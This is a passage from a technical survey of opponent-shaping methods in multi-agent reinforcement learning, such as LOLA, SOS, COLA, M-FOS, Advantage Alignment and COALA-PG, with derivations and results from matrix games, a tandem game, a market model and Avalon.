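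That last gradient is itself a policy gradient. It adds up the leader's later actions, each weighted by the follower's advantage at that point. Collecting everything that multiplies a given leader action gives the sum of the leader's own past advantages times the follower's present one, which is the product that resembled tit-for-tat. The leader can simply add the product to its ordinary advantage:

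$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

The leader can use $A^*_t$ in PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. It needs an extra critic for the follower's return, but it doesn't need second derivatives or simulated updates. The actions can also be continuous. Duque and colleagues show that LOQA's shaping term is the same except that it multiplies each past advantage by $1-\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)$.

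They also prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but it also limits the method. If both agents always defect, no action they take is better or worse than their average, so the product is zero and does not move them towards cooperation. Agents therefore have to learn reciprocity while they are still trying different actions. In the two-firm market, by contrast, LOLA moves the leader away from the Nash equilibrium of 4 units each.

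In a negotiation game with continuous bids, ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything and earned little. Advantage Alignment agents learned to leave each item to the agent that valued it more, and a player that always bids high could not exploit them.

The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents see only part of a map and apples stop growing back where the agents pick them all. Scores were scaled so that random agents score 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1. A group of five Advantage Alignment agents facing two exploiters averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of a public contest and reported the best of ten training runs, so the score doesn't represent a typical run. Later attempts to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment have not always succeeded.

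### Shaping beliefs

In some games, what matters most is what other players believe. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, study games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two spies among five players try to sabotage missions without being found out. Their method, D-BOS, differentiates through the way an observer updates its belief about the leader's role *z* after seeing action *a*:

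$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{\pi_{\theta_1}(a\mid o,z)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}\pi_{\theta_1}(a\mid o,z')\,b_t(z')}$$

Here *o* is what the observer thinks the leader can see. Suppose an observer considers the leader equally likely to be loyal or a spy, and loyal players take a certain action 80% of the time and spies 20%. Seeing the action raises the observer's belief that the leader is loyal to 0.8. If the leader instead took the action half the time as a spy, seeing it would raise the belief only to 0.62. The leader's parameters appear directly in the formula, so D-BOS can chain *k* of these updates and differentiate through them. A critic estimates the value of the resulting beliefs to the leader, so the reward determines whether the leader conceals or reveals its role.

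A belief over a few roles takes far fewer numbers to represent than a network's weights, and the update needs only first derivatives. But the method assumes that observers reason roughly by Bayes' rule and that the way they act on a given belief doesn't depend on the leader's parameters. D-BOS therefore shapes what the observers infer during a game but doesn't account for how their policies change between games, as LOLA does.

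The leader also has to guess what each observer sees. If its guesses distort the log-probabilities of its actions by at most ε per step, the error in the predicted belief after k steps is at most 2kε. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 after one step and 1 after five, on a scale where 2 means complete disagreement.

In Avalon, PPO won 34% of games and an earlier method that always rewards deception won 24%. D-BOS won 56% when it modelled each observer's view separately and looked one step ahead, a gain well outside the reported error. With one shared view for all observers, its best result was 42%, a gain within the noise. In Rescue-the-General, which is visually more complex, D-BOS won 21% when looking three steps ahead and 7% when looking five ahead, compared with 10% for PPO, but the standard error of the best result was 14 points. Sane and colleagues didn't compare D-BOS with LOLA, Advantage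 Alignment or M-FOS, which they judged too computationally demanding to run in their set-up. They also tested D-BOS only against opponents that had trained alongside it.

### How much experience shaping requires

In *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024) derive what they describe as the first bound on how much experience a shaping method needs. They analyse a simplified form of M-FOS, in which the leader plays a meta-game against a learning opponent. Their leader faces naive learners, rounds all policies to a grid and learns a table of values for the meta-game.

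In one version the leader observes every agent's policy, stored as a table with a number for each state and action. With *n* agents, |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and a grid spacing of *d*, the number of joint policies is at most

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{n|S||A|}}{d}+1\right)^{n|S||A|}$$

With a spacing of 0.1, this comes to about 2.8 million for one-round matching pennies and about $10^{39}$ for the memory-one prisoner's dilemma. Fung and colleagues couldn't fit the leader's table into memory even for matching pennies.

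In the other version, the leader observes only the last *h* rounds, and the bound on the experience needed grows like $(|S||A|)^{2nh}$. In matching pennies this is $16^h$, so remembering one more round multiplies the bound by 16. Fung and colleagues trained leaders with memories of two, three and four rounds, with three runs for each length, and judged the growth in training time consistent with the prediction. They let the leader choose only heads or tails, instead of a whole policy, to keep the table small.

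These are upper limits for a learner that treats every entry in its table separately. A neural network can generalise from one policy to similar ones, and M-FOS has learned to shape opponents in Coin Game, where such a table would be impractically large. The bound therefore explains why tabular shaping fails beyond the smallest games, but it is a poor guide to how much experience M-FOS or the gradient methods need. Rounding the policies also loosens the guarantee, because it leaves a gap to the best achievable return that more experience can't close.

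## What happens when every agent tries to lead?

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents play each other, both assumptions are wrong. This mistake did no visible harm in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but in the two-firm market it costs both firms money.

Suppose each firm maximises the profit it would earn after one naive step by its rival. The first firm expects its rival's output to become *y*′ = *y* + η(12 − *x* − 2*y*), and its own gradient is 12 − 2*x* − *y*′ + η*x*. By symmetry, both firms come to rest at the same output *q*. Setting the gradient to zero there gives

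$$q=\frac{12(1-\eta)}{3-4\eta}$$

With η = 0.25, each firm produces 4.5 units, the price falls to 3 and each earns 13.5, compared with 16 each for two naive learners. At the resting point, each firm expects the other to cut its output by 0.375 at the next step. Neither does, because each is waiting for the other to cut.

The table compares the possible pairings at η = 0.25, with the row firm's profit first.

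| | Rival learns naively | Rival leads |
|---|---|---|
| Firm learns naively | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Firm leads | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

A firm earns more by leading, whichever rule its rival uses, but both firms earn less when both lead than when neither does. The choice of learning rule is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, and a larger η makes the dilemma worse. At η = 0.5, a lone leader earns the full Stackelberg profit of 18, but two leaders produce 6 units each, so the price drops to zero and neither earns anything.

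### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues constructed a game in which two LOLA agents fail in the same way. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push their pedals with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. To move together they need *x* ≈ −*y*, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

$$L_1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L_2=(x+y)^2-2y$$

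The gradient of each rider's loss with respect to its own variable is 2(*x* + *y*) − 2, so naive learners stop wherever *x* + *y* = 1. The two losses sum to zero at every such point, and both are zero when *x* = *y*.

These are stable fixed points, where every agent's own gradient is zero and the matrix *H* of the gradients' derivatives is positive semi-definite, so following the gradients after a small displacement doesn't move the agents further away. The second condition excludes some poor Nash equilibria. For example, if two agents choose *x* and *y* and both have the loss *xy*, neither gains by moving alone from *x* = *y* = 0, but they can lower their loss without limit by moving in opposite directions.

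Letcher and colleagues use one number, α, for both the step size and the look-ahead rate, and they keep LOLA's prediction term. Writing *s* for *x* + *y*, each rider's LOLA gradient is

$$\underbrace{2(s-1)}_{\text{naive gradient}}\ \underbrace{-\,4\alpha(s-1)}_{\text{prediction term}}\ \underbrace{-\,4\alpha s}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

At *s* = 1 the naive gradient and the prediction term disappear, but the shaping term is −4α. Each rider pushes harder because this gives the other a reason to ease off, and less force from the other would lower the first rider's loss. Since both push, the riders come to rest only when

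$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1, the total force is 1.33, and at an equal split each rider loses 0.44 instead of 0. With α = 0.2, the total is 3 and each loses 6. At α = 0.25, there is no fixed point, and the riders keep pushing harder.

The same decomposition applies to any game. Let ξ collect all the agents' own gradients, let $H_o$ be the part of *H* that holds the mixed derivatives between agents, and let χ collect the shaping terms. The LOLA gradient is then

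$$\xi-\alpha H_o\,\xi-\alpha\chi$$

At a fixed point ξ is zero, which leaves −αχ, and this is usually not zero. Letcher and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "arrogant".

The shaping term helps a LOLA rider when its partner is naive, and harms it only when the partner also tries to lead. With α = 0.1, a single LOLA rider pushes a little harder at every step and the naive rider pedals backwards to compensate, while their total settles at 1.125. Both losses are unbounded, with the leader's falling and the partner's rising.

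### Removing the shaping term or fading it out

Without its shaping term, LOLA becomes LookAhead, which preserves fixed points. Letcher and colleagues argue that LookAhead's assumption is also more accurate in one respect, because the other agent can't react to an agent's new parameters until the next step.

LookAhead provably converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough, α is small enough and *H* is invertible there. This holds for any number of agents and any sufficiently smooth losses, whereas Zhang and Lesser's earlier guarantee covered two players with two actions each. In the toy game with payoffs *xy* and −*xy*, the matrix that governs small displacements has eigenvalues ±*i* for naive learners, so they circle the equilibrium without being drawn in. LookAhead's prediction term changes the eigenvalues to α ± *i*, and the added α pulls the agents towards the equilibrium.

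The theorem doesn't cover the tandem game, where *H* has no inverse because the fixed points form a line. A direct calculation shows that LookAhead riders still approach *x* + *y* = 1 for any α below 0.5.

LookAhead gives up cooperation in return for this stability, since its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), also by Letcher and colleagues, keeps a variable share *p* of the shaping term:

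$$\xi_p=(I-\alpha H_o)\,\xi-p\,\alpha\chi$$

With *p* = 0 this is LookAhead, and with *p* = 1 it is LOLA. At every step, SOS uses the smaller of two values for *p*:

- The alignment value is 1 if the shaping term agrees with LookAhead's direction. If the two conflict, it shrinks the shaping term until it cancels at most a fraction *a* of LookAhead's movement.
- The proximity value is 1 while the length of ξ is above a threshold *b*. Below the threshold it is the squared length of ξ, so shaping fades out near a fixed point.

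Suppose the two riders start at *x* + *y* = 1.33, where LOLA would converge with α = 0.1. The shaping term there exactly cancels LookAhead's movement. With *a* = 0.5, SOS halves the shaping term, so *x* + *y* falls towards 1.

Letcher and colleagues prove that, for small α, SOS can converge only to fixed points, and that it converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. If SOS starts at a random point near a strict saddle, where *H* has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, it almost surely escapes. None of these results guarantees convergence from an arbitrary starting point.

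In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS agents had an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA agents. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and did as well as LOLA agents. Letcher and colleagues also trained generative adversarial networks on data with many separate clusters. The networks covered all the clusters when trained with SOS, but took much longer with LookAhead. With LOLA they also covered the clusters, but often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations.

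### When the agents want the same thing

Two leaders can also interfere with each other when their rewards are identical. *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation* (Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which both agents get a higher reward if they choose the same action.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The first agent chooses A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.25. If they learn naively, in small steps, both end up choosing A. If both use LookAhead with a look-ahead rate of 1, the first agent expects the second's probability of choosing A to rise to 0.85, so it moves further towards A. The second expects the first's to fall to 0.3, so it moves further towards B. Each adapts to a change that the other never makes, and they end up permanently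 mismatched, with the first choosing A and the second choosing B.

Let *g* be the difference between the rewards for a match and a mismatch. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that LookAhead agents can fail in this way when *g* is above 1/(2η), and LOLA agents when *g* is above 1/(4η). Naive learners never fail in this way. The result is consistent with LookAhead's convergence theorem, which assumes a small step, but it shows that how small the step must be depends on the size of the rewards.

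The proposed solution is to assign roles. The leader plans a LOLA step, correctly assuming that the other agent is a follower, and the follower responds to the leader's planned parameters without trying to shape them. With these roles, the agents never miscoordinate in the two-action game.

Bighashdel and colleagues also tested a game with three actions, using 500 random starts. Agreeing on the first or third action earned 10 and agreeing on the second earned 2, but combining the first with the third brought a penalty. As the penalty grew, LOLA and LookAhead pairs increasingly miscoordinated, and naive learners settled for the safe reward of 2. The leader and follower earned 10 regardless of the penalty. These results show that roles can help, but the games are very small and use exact derivatives, so they don't show how well the method scales.

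The researchers assigned the roles at random, which is harmless when the agents share a reward. In the market, the Stackelberg leader earns 18 and the follower 9, so both firms would want to lead.

### Looking further ahead at the wrong opponent

LOLA's mistake about its partner becomes more serious when it anticipates more steps. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of LOLA agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, varying the number of naive steps the agents anticipated. Pairs cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead.

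The proposed explanation is that each leader simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the partner, which is also trying to lead and is hard to exploit. After many steps, it has become an ordinary naive learner. The best strategy against a naive learner is to extort it, which means making cooperation its best option while taking most of the benefit, so both leaders try to extort each other.

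Meulemans and colleagues tested this by training a new naive learner against a LOLA policy that had been trained with 20 anticipated steps. The naive learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the LOLA policy was extortionate rather than always defecting. Adding the naive gradient to the LOLA update, which takes the partner's actual policy into account, improved the results of pairs that looked many steps ahead.

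A related effect appeared in agents that observe the other players' learning over many episodes. A group of only these agents stayed in mutual defection, while a group that also included naive learners reached cooperation. Without naive learners, the agents no longer saw others learn, so they had no evidence that their behaviour could change what others did later.

### Correcting the assumption

A leader could instead assume that its partner is also a leader. Willi and colleagues define higher-order LOLA by repeating LOLA's reasoning:

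$$h_1^{n+1}=-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}L_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+h_2^{n}\big)$$

Here $h_1^n$ is agent 1's update at order *n*, and agent 2's update has the same form. Order 0 is naive learning, order 1 is LOLA, and an agent of any higher order models its partner as one order lower. Two agents of the same order therefore underestimate each other by one order. If the updates converge as the order rises, this error vanishes.

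In the two-firm market with α = 0.25 they do converge:

| Order used by both firms | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 4 | 16 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 4.11 | 15.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 14.88 |
| limit | 4.2 | 15.12 |

In other cases the updates grow rapidly as the order rises. In the tandem game with α = 1, if two riders are at a fixed point, where naive learners would stay put, LOLA makes each rider increase its force by 4, order 2 by 12 and order 3 by 28. Willi and colleagues measured inconsistency as the sum of squared differences between each agent's update and the correct response to its partner's actual update function. From LOLA to order 6, this sum fell from 0.08 to 0.000002 with α = 0.1, but rose from 128 to 131,072 with α = 1.

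Consistent LOLA (COLA), the method that Willi and colleagues propose, avoids the sequence. It looks directly for two update functions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that are correct about each other:

$$f_1=-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1}L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+f_2),\qquad f_2=-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2}L_2(\theta_1+f_1,\theta_2)$$

Two small neural networks compute the updates from both agents' parameters. Willi and colleagues train these networks on randomly sampled parameters to make the two sides of each equation match, then use them to train the agents. This requires only second derivatives, while each further order of LOLA requires derivatives of a higher order.

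An agent's predictions are correct only if its partner uses the matching function. The tandem game has more than one consistent pair of functions, so two developers could each solve the equations and still build agents that predict each other wrongly. In practice, separate training runs tended to produce similar solutions.

### What consistency changes

COLA can converge at much higher look-ahead rates than LOLA and SOS. Willi and colleagues prove that in the toy game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, LOLA and SOS diverge for every look-ahead rate α above 1, while the only consistent pair of linear updates converges for every α, and faster as α grows. With α = 2, a LOLA update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about seven, whereas a consistent update reduces it to a quarter. In matching pennies with α = 10, COLA converged quickly, while LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge.

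High look-ahead rates also sometimes led to better outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. With low look-ahead rates, every method settled on the unequal split. With a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the equal split.

In Chicken, two cars drive towards each other, and both drivers receive a reward of -100 if they crash. At high look-ahead rates, COLA agents learned to swerve, and so did LOLA agents that differentiated the original objective. LOLA agents that used the Taylor expansion crashed, as did SOS agents. Willi and colleagues found no other game in which the two versions of LOLA behaved differently.

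COLA succeeded less clearly in the prisoner's dilemma. With a low look-ahead rate of 0.03, all methods defected. With a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff. Willi and colleagues state that COLA doesn't find tit-for-tat, but elsewhere describe the learned policy as a noisier strategy that resembles it. The networks also failed to become fully consistent in this game. Their remaining error was 1.06 at the high rate and 0.16 at the low rate, where ordinary LOLA's was 0.002. We therefore can't infer much from this result about how truly consistent agents would play.

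Letcher and colleagues had suspected that LOLA's false assumption about its partner was the reason it abandons fixed points. Willi and colleagues refute this with the tandem game, where consistent agents abandon them too. Their formulas for the consistent linear updates that converge imply a resting point of

$$x+y=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+8\alpha}}{2}$$

At an equal split, each rider loses exactly 2α. With α = 0.1 that is 0.2, compared with 0.44 for LOLA and 0 at the fixed point. Consistent firms in the market likewise settle at 4.2 units instead of 4. Each agent now predicts the other's reaction correctly, but it still tries to provoke that reaction because it gains by doing so. With α = 1, consistent riders converge but lose 2 each, so convergence at a high look-ahead rate does not show that the outcome is good.

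### Competitive gradient descent

For a few years, there seemed to be a simple formula for infinitely high-order LOLA. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, let both agents choose their next steps by solving a small game. Each agent's loss in that game is a local approximation that includes the interaction between the two steps, plus a penalty for large steps. The Nash equilibrium of the small game gives the update

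$$-\alpha\,(I+\alpha H_o)^{-1}\,\xi=-\alpha\big(\xi-\alpha H_o\,\xi+\alpha^2H_o^2\,\xi-\dots\big)$$

The expansion on the right holds for small α. Schäfer and Anandkumar interpret it as a chain of reasoning in which each agent thinks about what the other thinks, and write that it would recover high-order LOLA.

Willi and colleagues prove that this is wrong. The first two terms are LookAhead, the later ones are higher orders of LookAhead, and none of them contains χ. In the small game, each agent takes the other's step as given when choosing its own, so it never tries to influence that step. *Approximate exploitability descent via learned best responses*, or *ApproxED* (2023), adopts the correction when it describes a version for more than two players.

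Competitive gradient descent is still useful as a stable way to predict the other agent's update. In the tandem game, each update multiplies the distance from *x* + *y* = 1 by (1 − 2α)/(1 + 2α), which is always between −1 and 1, so the riders converge to a fixed point for any α. For zero-sum games, Schäfer and Anandkumar prove local convergence without shrinking the step size when the agents affect each other more strongly. But Willi and colleagues found that the method leads to mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, as LookAhead does.

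### Are fixed points worth preserving?

Mutual defection is a fixed point for naive learners, so a method that reliably converges to fixed points may converge to this one. To allow for this in SOS, Letcher and colleagues set the threshold *b* to only 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so that the shaping term wouldn't fade near poor fixed points. Their theorems hold for any *b* between 0 and 1, but don't establish which fixed point the agents will reach.

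Preserving fixed points also conflicts with leading. The Stackelberg outcome in the market isn't a fixed point, so a lone leader that applied the SOS rules to its own update would stop at 4 units against a naive follower and gain nothing from leading.

Even in the tandem game, the fixed points aren't the best the riders can do. In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that with *x* = *y* = 0.25 each rider has a loss of −0.25, better than the 0 they get by splitting a total force of 1. This isn't an equilibrium, because each could do better by pushing harder alone. In their version of Stag Hunt, two players earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. Both outcomes are equilibria. LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent all averaged about 0.9, close to the hare outcome.

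Qiao and colleagues designed agents that minimise their own loss plus a multiple of the other agent's loss, and that learn this multiple during training. Pairs of these agents reached a loss of about −0.25 each in the tandem game and earned 3.99 each in Stag Hunt. But when one of them played the tandem game against a LOLA agent, the LOLA agent exploited its cooperativeness. In Stag Hunt, Qiao and colleagues' agent became hostile towards agents that used the older methods and earned 1, the payoff for hunting hare.

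A more informative test is whether each agent does at least as well as it would if all agents learned naively. LOLA pairs pass this test in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, as Foerster and colleagues found, but fail it in the market and the tandem game. This is likely because a policy in the iterated game can respond to the other player's actions, so a leader can shape its partner's behaviour by rewarding cooperation. A firm or a rider chooses only a single number, so it can make the other back down only by choosing more aggressively itself.

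## Can a leader steer other learners without differentiating through their updates?

A leader can also learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects other learners. It plays against them while they learn, adds up its rewards over many episodes, and changes its behaviour to raise the total. In Escape Room, for example, a payment benefits the giver in later episodes, after the recipient has learned from it. The total includes that benefit, so the giver doesn't need a formula for the recipient's update.

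### The meta-game

M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, applies this idea to whole policies. One step of its meta-game is a full episode of the original game. After each episode the follower updates its policy with its own learning algorithm, and the leader picks its next policy with a learned rule, the meta-policy μ. Training maximises the leader's total return over a lifetime, meaning the *M* episodes that begin with a fresh follower:

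$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_1\big(\theta_1^{m},\theta_2^{m}\big)\Big]$$

The superscripts are episode numbers. The follower's learning is now part of the environment, so the leader has a single-agent problem, and any reinforcement learning method can be tried on it.

In matrix games, the meta-policy is a small network that takes both players' memory-one policies as input and outputs the leader's next one. Each lifetime lasts 100 episodes. M-FOS therefore has access to the follower's parameters in these games, but not to its learning rule or rewards. In Coin Game, it has access only to the record of play. The meta-policy condenses the last batch of episodes into a vector, and a second network plays the game with that vector as an extra input. The second network's memory resets each episode. Lu and colleagues trained the Coin Game agents with PPO. For matrix games they also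 tried a genetic algorithm, which scores many randomly altered copies of the meta-policy and keeps the best.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which trains over similar lifetimes but differentiates through the updates in them. It learns only the leader's initial parameters. During training, it samples initial policies for the other agents, has every agent take a series of policy gradient steps, and moves the leader's initial parameters in the direction that raises its returns after those steps. Once deployed, the leader starts from the learned parameters and takes ordinary policy gradient steps, as the other agents do. According to Lu and colleagues, the method could handle only seven updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. To compare methods over 100 updates, they built M-MAML, a variant that uses exact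 returns and gradients. M-MAML learned an initial policy close to tit-for-tat.

The table gives average rewards per round in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS first, for each way of training it.

| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

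Only the genetic algorithm found a way to exploit LOLA. With PPO, the two agents cooperated. Lu and colleagues' main result uses whichever optimiser did better against each opponent. This shows what a leader can find but overstates what either method finds reliably.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner is cooperating, then alternates between an extortionate policy and defection. In matching pennies, M-FOS wins 0.20 per round from a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA. It does this by repeatedly leading the learner into a predictable strategy and changing its own play before the learner adjusts.

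In Chicken, the result depended on the first episode. LOLA tends to drive straight ahead after a single update, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve. M-FOS scored −0.94 and LOLA scored 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

If both agents use M-FOS, neither wrongly treats the other as naive. But they are independent learners in the meta-game, where they can get stuck in mutual defection just as naive learners do in the original game. Lu and colleagues therefore first pair each M-FOS agent with naive learners, then gradually replace the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Trained this way, M-FOS pairs averaged −1.01 and mostly played tit-for-tat.

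### A leader that never changes its policy

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler leader, which plays one fixed policy throughout the follower's lifetime and updates only after that lifetime ends. The leader has no memory beyond the previous round. In the paper's matrix games, a lifetime is 50 gradient steps by the follower, and training consists of 10,000 lifetimes in sequence.

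They train this leader either by differentiating through the follower's whole learning history or by using evolution strategies. In the second method, 256 randomly shifted copies of the leader's policy each play a lifetime, and the leader moves towards the copies that earned more. Across the twelve symmetric games with two players and two actions, both versions did as well as the best of several standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and they did significantly better in the prisoner's dilemma.

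Balaguer and colleagues also tested a leader on people. Four players with unequal endowments chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and the leader decided how to divide it. The leader had been trained by differentiation on simulated learners to maximise the players' total welfare. In an experiment with 236 groups, it achieved higher welfare than the four standard ways of dividing the fund, as it had in simulation. However, many people dropped out, and the software replaced their choices with random ones. The researchers removed these random choices, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but removing them can't undo their effect on the players who stayed.

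### Memory within and between episodes

A fixed policy can't exploit a follower that learns the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the leader would have to play all three moves equally often, since the follower would learn to beat anything else. A leader that remembers earlier episodes can notice what the follower has learned and change its play.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of memory in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. History covers the current episode and lets a leader reciprocate. Context covers earlier episodes and reveals how the follower is learning. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two. Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, uses one recurrent network that keeps its memory from episode to episode and clears it only when a new follower arrives. They train the network with evolution strategies.

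They compared the methods against naive learners in Coin Game and in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies that agents play by moving around a map. The table gives rewards per episode, averaged over 100 runs, with the leader's reward first.

| Leader | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a map | Matching pennies on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
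| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| M-FOS, reinforcement learning | 0.94, −0.23 | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.04, −0.04 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The Good Shepherd gains nothing in matching pennies, as expected from the argument about rock-paper-scissors, but it does best of all in Coin Game. Khan and colleagues conclude that Coin Game is a poor test because simple strategies are enough to shape a learner there. M-FOS's earlier success in that game is therefore weaker evidence that it scales. The optimiser again matters a great deal, since M-FOS earns twice as much in the prisoner's dilemma with evolution strategies as with reinforcement learning.

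### An unbiased policy gradient

Meulemans and colleagues trace part of that weakness to a mistake in how the leader's policy gradient weighs the current episode against later ones. A follower usually plays a batch of *B* copies of the game in parallel and averages over them to make each update. A leader's action in one copy affects the rest of the current episode only in that copy, but through the follower's update it affects all later episodes in every copy.

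Their method, COALA-PG, takes the leader's average return over the copies as its objective and applies the policy gradient theorem to it. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_l^b\mid h_l^b)\Big(\frac{1}{B}N_l^b+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}F_l^{b'}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_l^b$ is everything the leader has seen in copy *b* up to step *l*, across all episodes. $N_l^b$ is what the leader still earns in the current episode of that copy, and $F_l^{b'}$ is what it earns in all later episodes of copy *b*′. The published M-FOS code leaves out the 1/*B* in front of $N_l^b$.

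Suppose *B* is 16 and cooperating now lowers the leader's reward by 1 in one copy, but shifts the follower's update so that the leader later earns 0.1 more in every copy. Averaged over the copies, the reduction is about 0.06 and the gain is 0.1, so the leader should cooperate. Without the factor, the leader weighs the full reduction of 1 against a gain of 0.1 and learns to defect. Larger batches make the error worse. The error doesn't affect M-FOS's results in matrix games, where the leader uses exact returns instead of sampled episodes.

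COALA-PG needs no second derivatives because it treats the follower's update as another random event whose probability depends on the leader's actions. It is closely related to LOLA. If the leader ignores earlier episodes and each naive learner starts from its partner's current parameters, COALA-PG estimates the gradient of a LOLA-like objective that counts the return after every anticipated update. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that LOLA's explicit derivatives provide more detailed information when the model of the follower is accurate.

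In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a leader trained with COALA-PG played followers that learned over 20 episodes. The leader was a recurrent network that remembered all 20 episodes. It encouraged naive learners to cooperate early on and exploited them towards the end, while a leader trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. In a second experiment, three quarters of each leader's opponents were naive and the rest were other leaders, and leaders were not told which kind they faced. COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, but agents trained with the M-FOS rule did not. When a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, alongside naive learners, both received a reward of about 0.85 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

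In CleanUp-lite, a small two-player Cleanup in which agents can also freeze each other with a "zap", COALA-PG leaders earned more than the other leaders. The naive learners facing them zapped less and did more of the cleaning, yet also earned more than against the other leaders. Leaders that played each other shared the cleaning more evenly. Each result comes from five runs.

### Followers that learn within an episode

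The methods so far assume a follower that updates its parameters between episodes. Weis and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents are sequence models that can adapt to a partner from the history of their interaction without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. When a follower adapts within an episode, the leader's return for that episode includes the effect, so standard reinforcement learning can learn from it.

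Each agent plays 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy, and has to work out what it is facing from the other player's moves. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard actor-critic method and others with a new algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement, in which the sequence model also predicts how the game will continue. The agent uses this model to simulate continuations and estimate the value *Q* of each action, multiplies the model's action probabilities by exp(β*Q*), and retrains the model on the resulting play.

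Agents of both kinds learned to cooperate, over ten runs. They learned to defect if they trained only against each other, and also if they were told at the start which opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues explain this with three further experiments:

- An agent trained only on random memory-one policies learned to find the best response to each within an episode.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it.
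- Two such extortionate agents, trained against each other, pushed each other into cooperation.

An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the episode, so its partner has no adaptation to steer. The mixture of opponents therefore serves the same purpose as the separate naive learners in COALA-PG. The evidence is limited to one game with small networks. Large language models also learn in context, but whether they would come to cooperate in the same way was not tested here.

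### A learned update rule

In Shaper and COALA-PG, one network both plays the game and adapts to the follower. DUOS, a method from Lee and colleagues, separates these roles by training a second network, the meta-network, to serve as the leader's update rule.

After each match, the meta-network takes as input the leader's payoff matrix and a summary of each of the five situations a memory-one player can be in. Each summary gives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent took the first of the two actions, how likely the leader was to take that action, and the leader's average payoff. For each situation, the meta-network outputs a change in the log-odds of the leader taking the first action, and the leader adjusts its policy network to produce those changes. The meta-network does not receive the opponent's parameters, learning rule or payoffs.

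To train the rule, Lee and colleagues add random noise to its outputs and check whether the leader does better afterwards. If the rule proposes a change *y* and the leader applies the noisy version *ỹ*, the estimated gradient for the rule's parameters *ω* is

$$(G-b)\,\frac{\tilde y-y}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_{\omega}\,y$$

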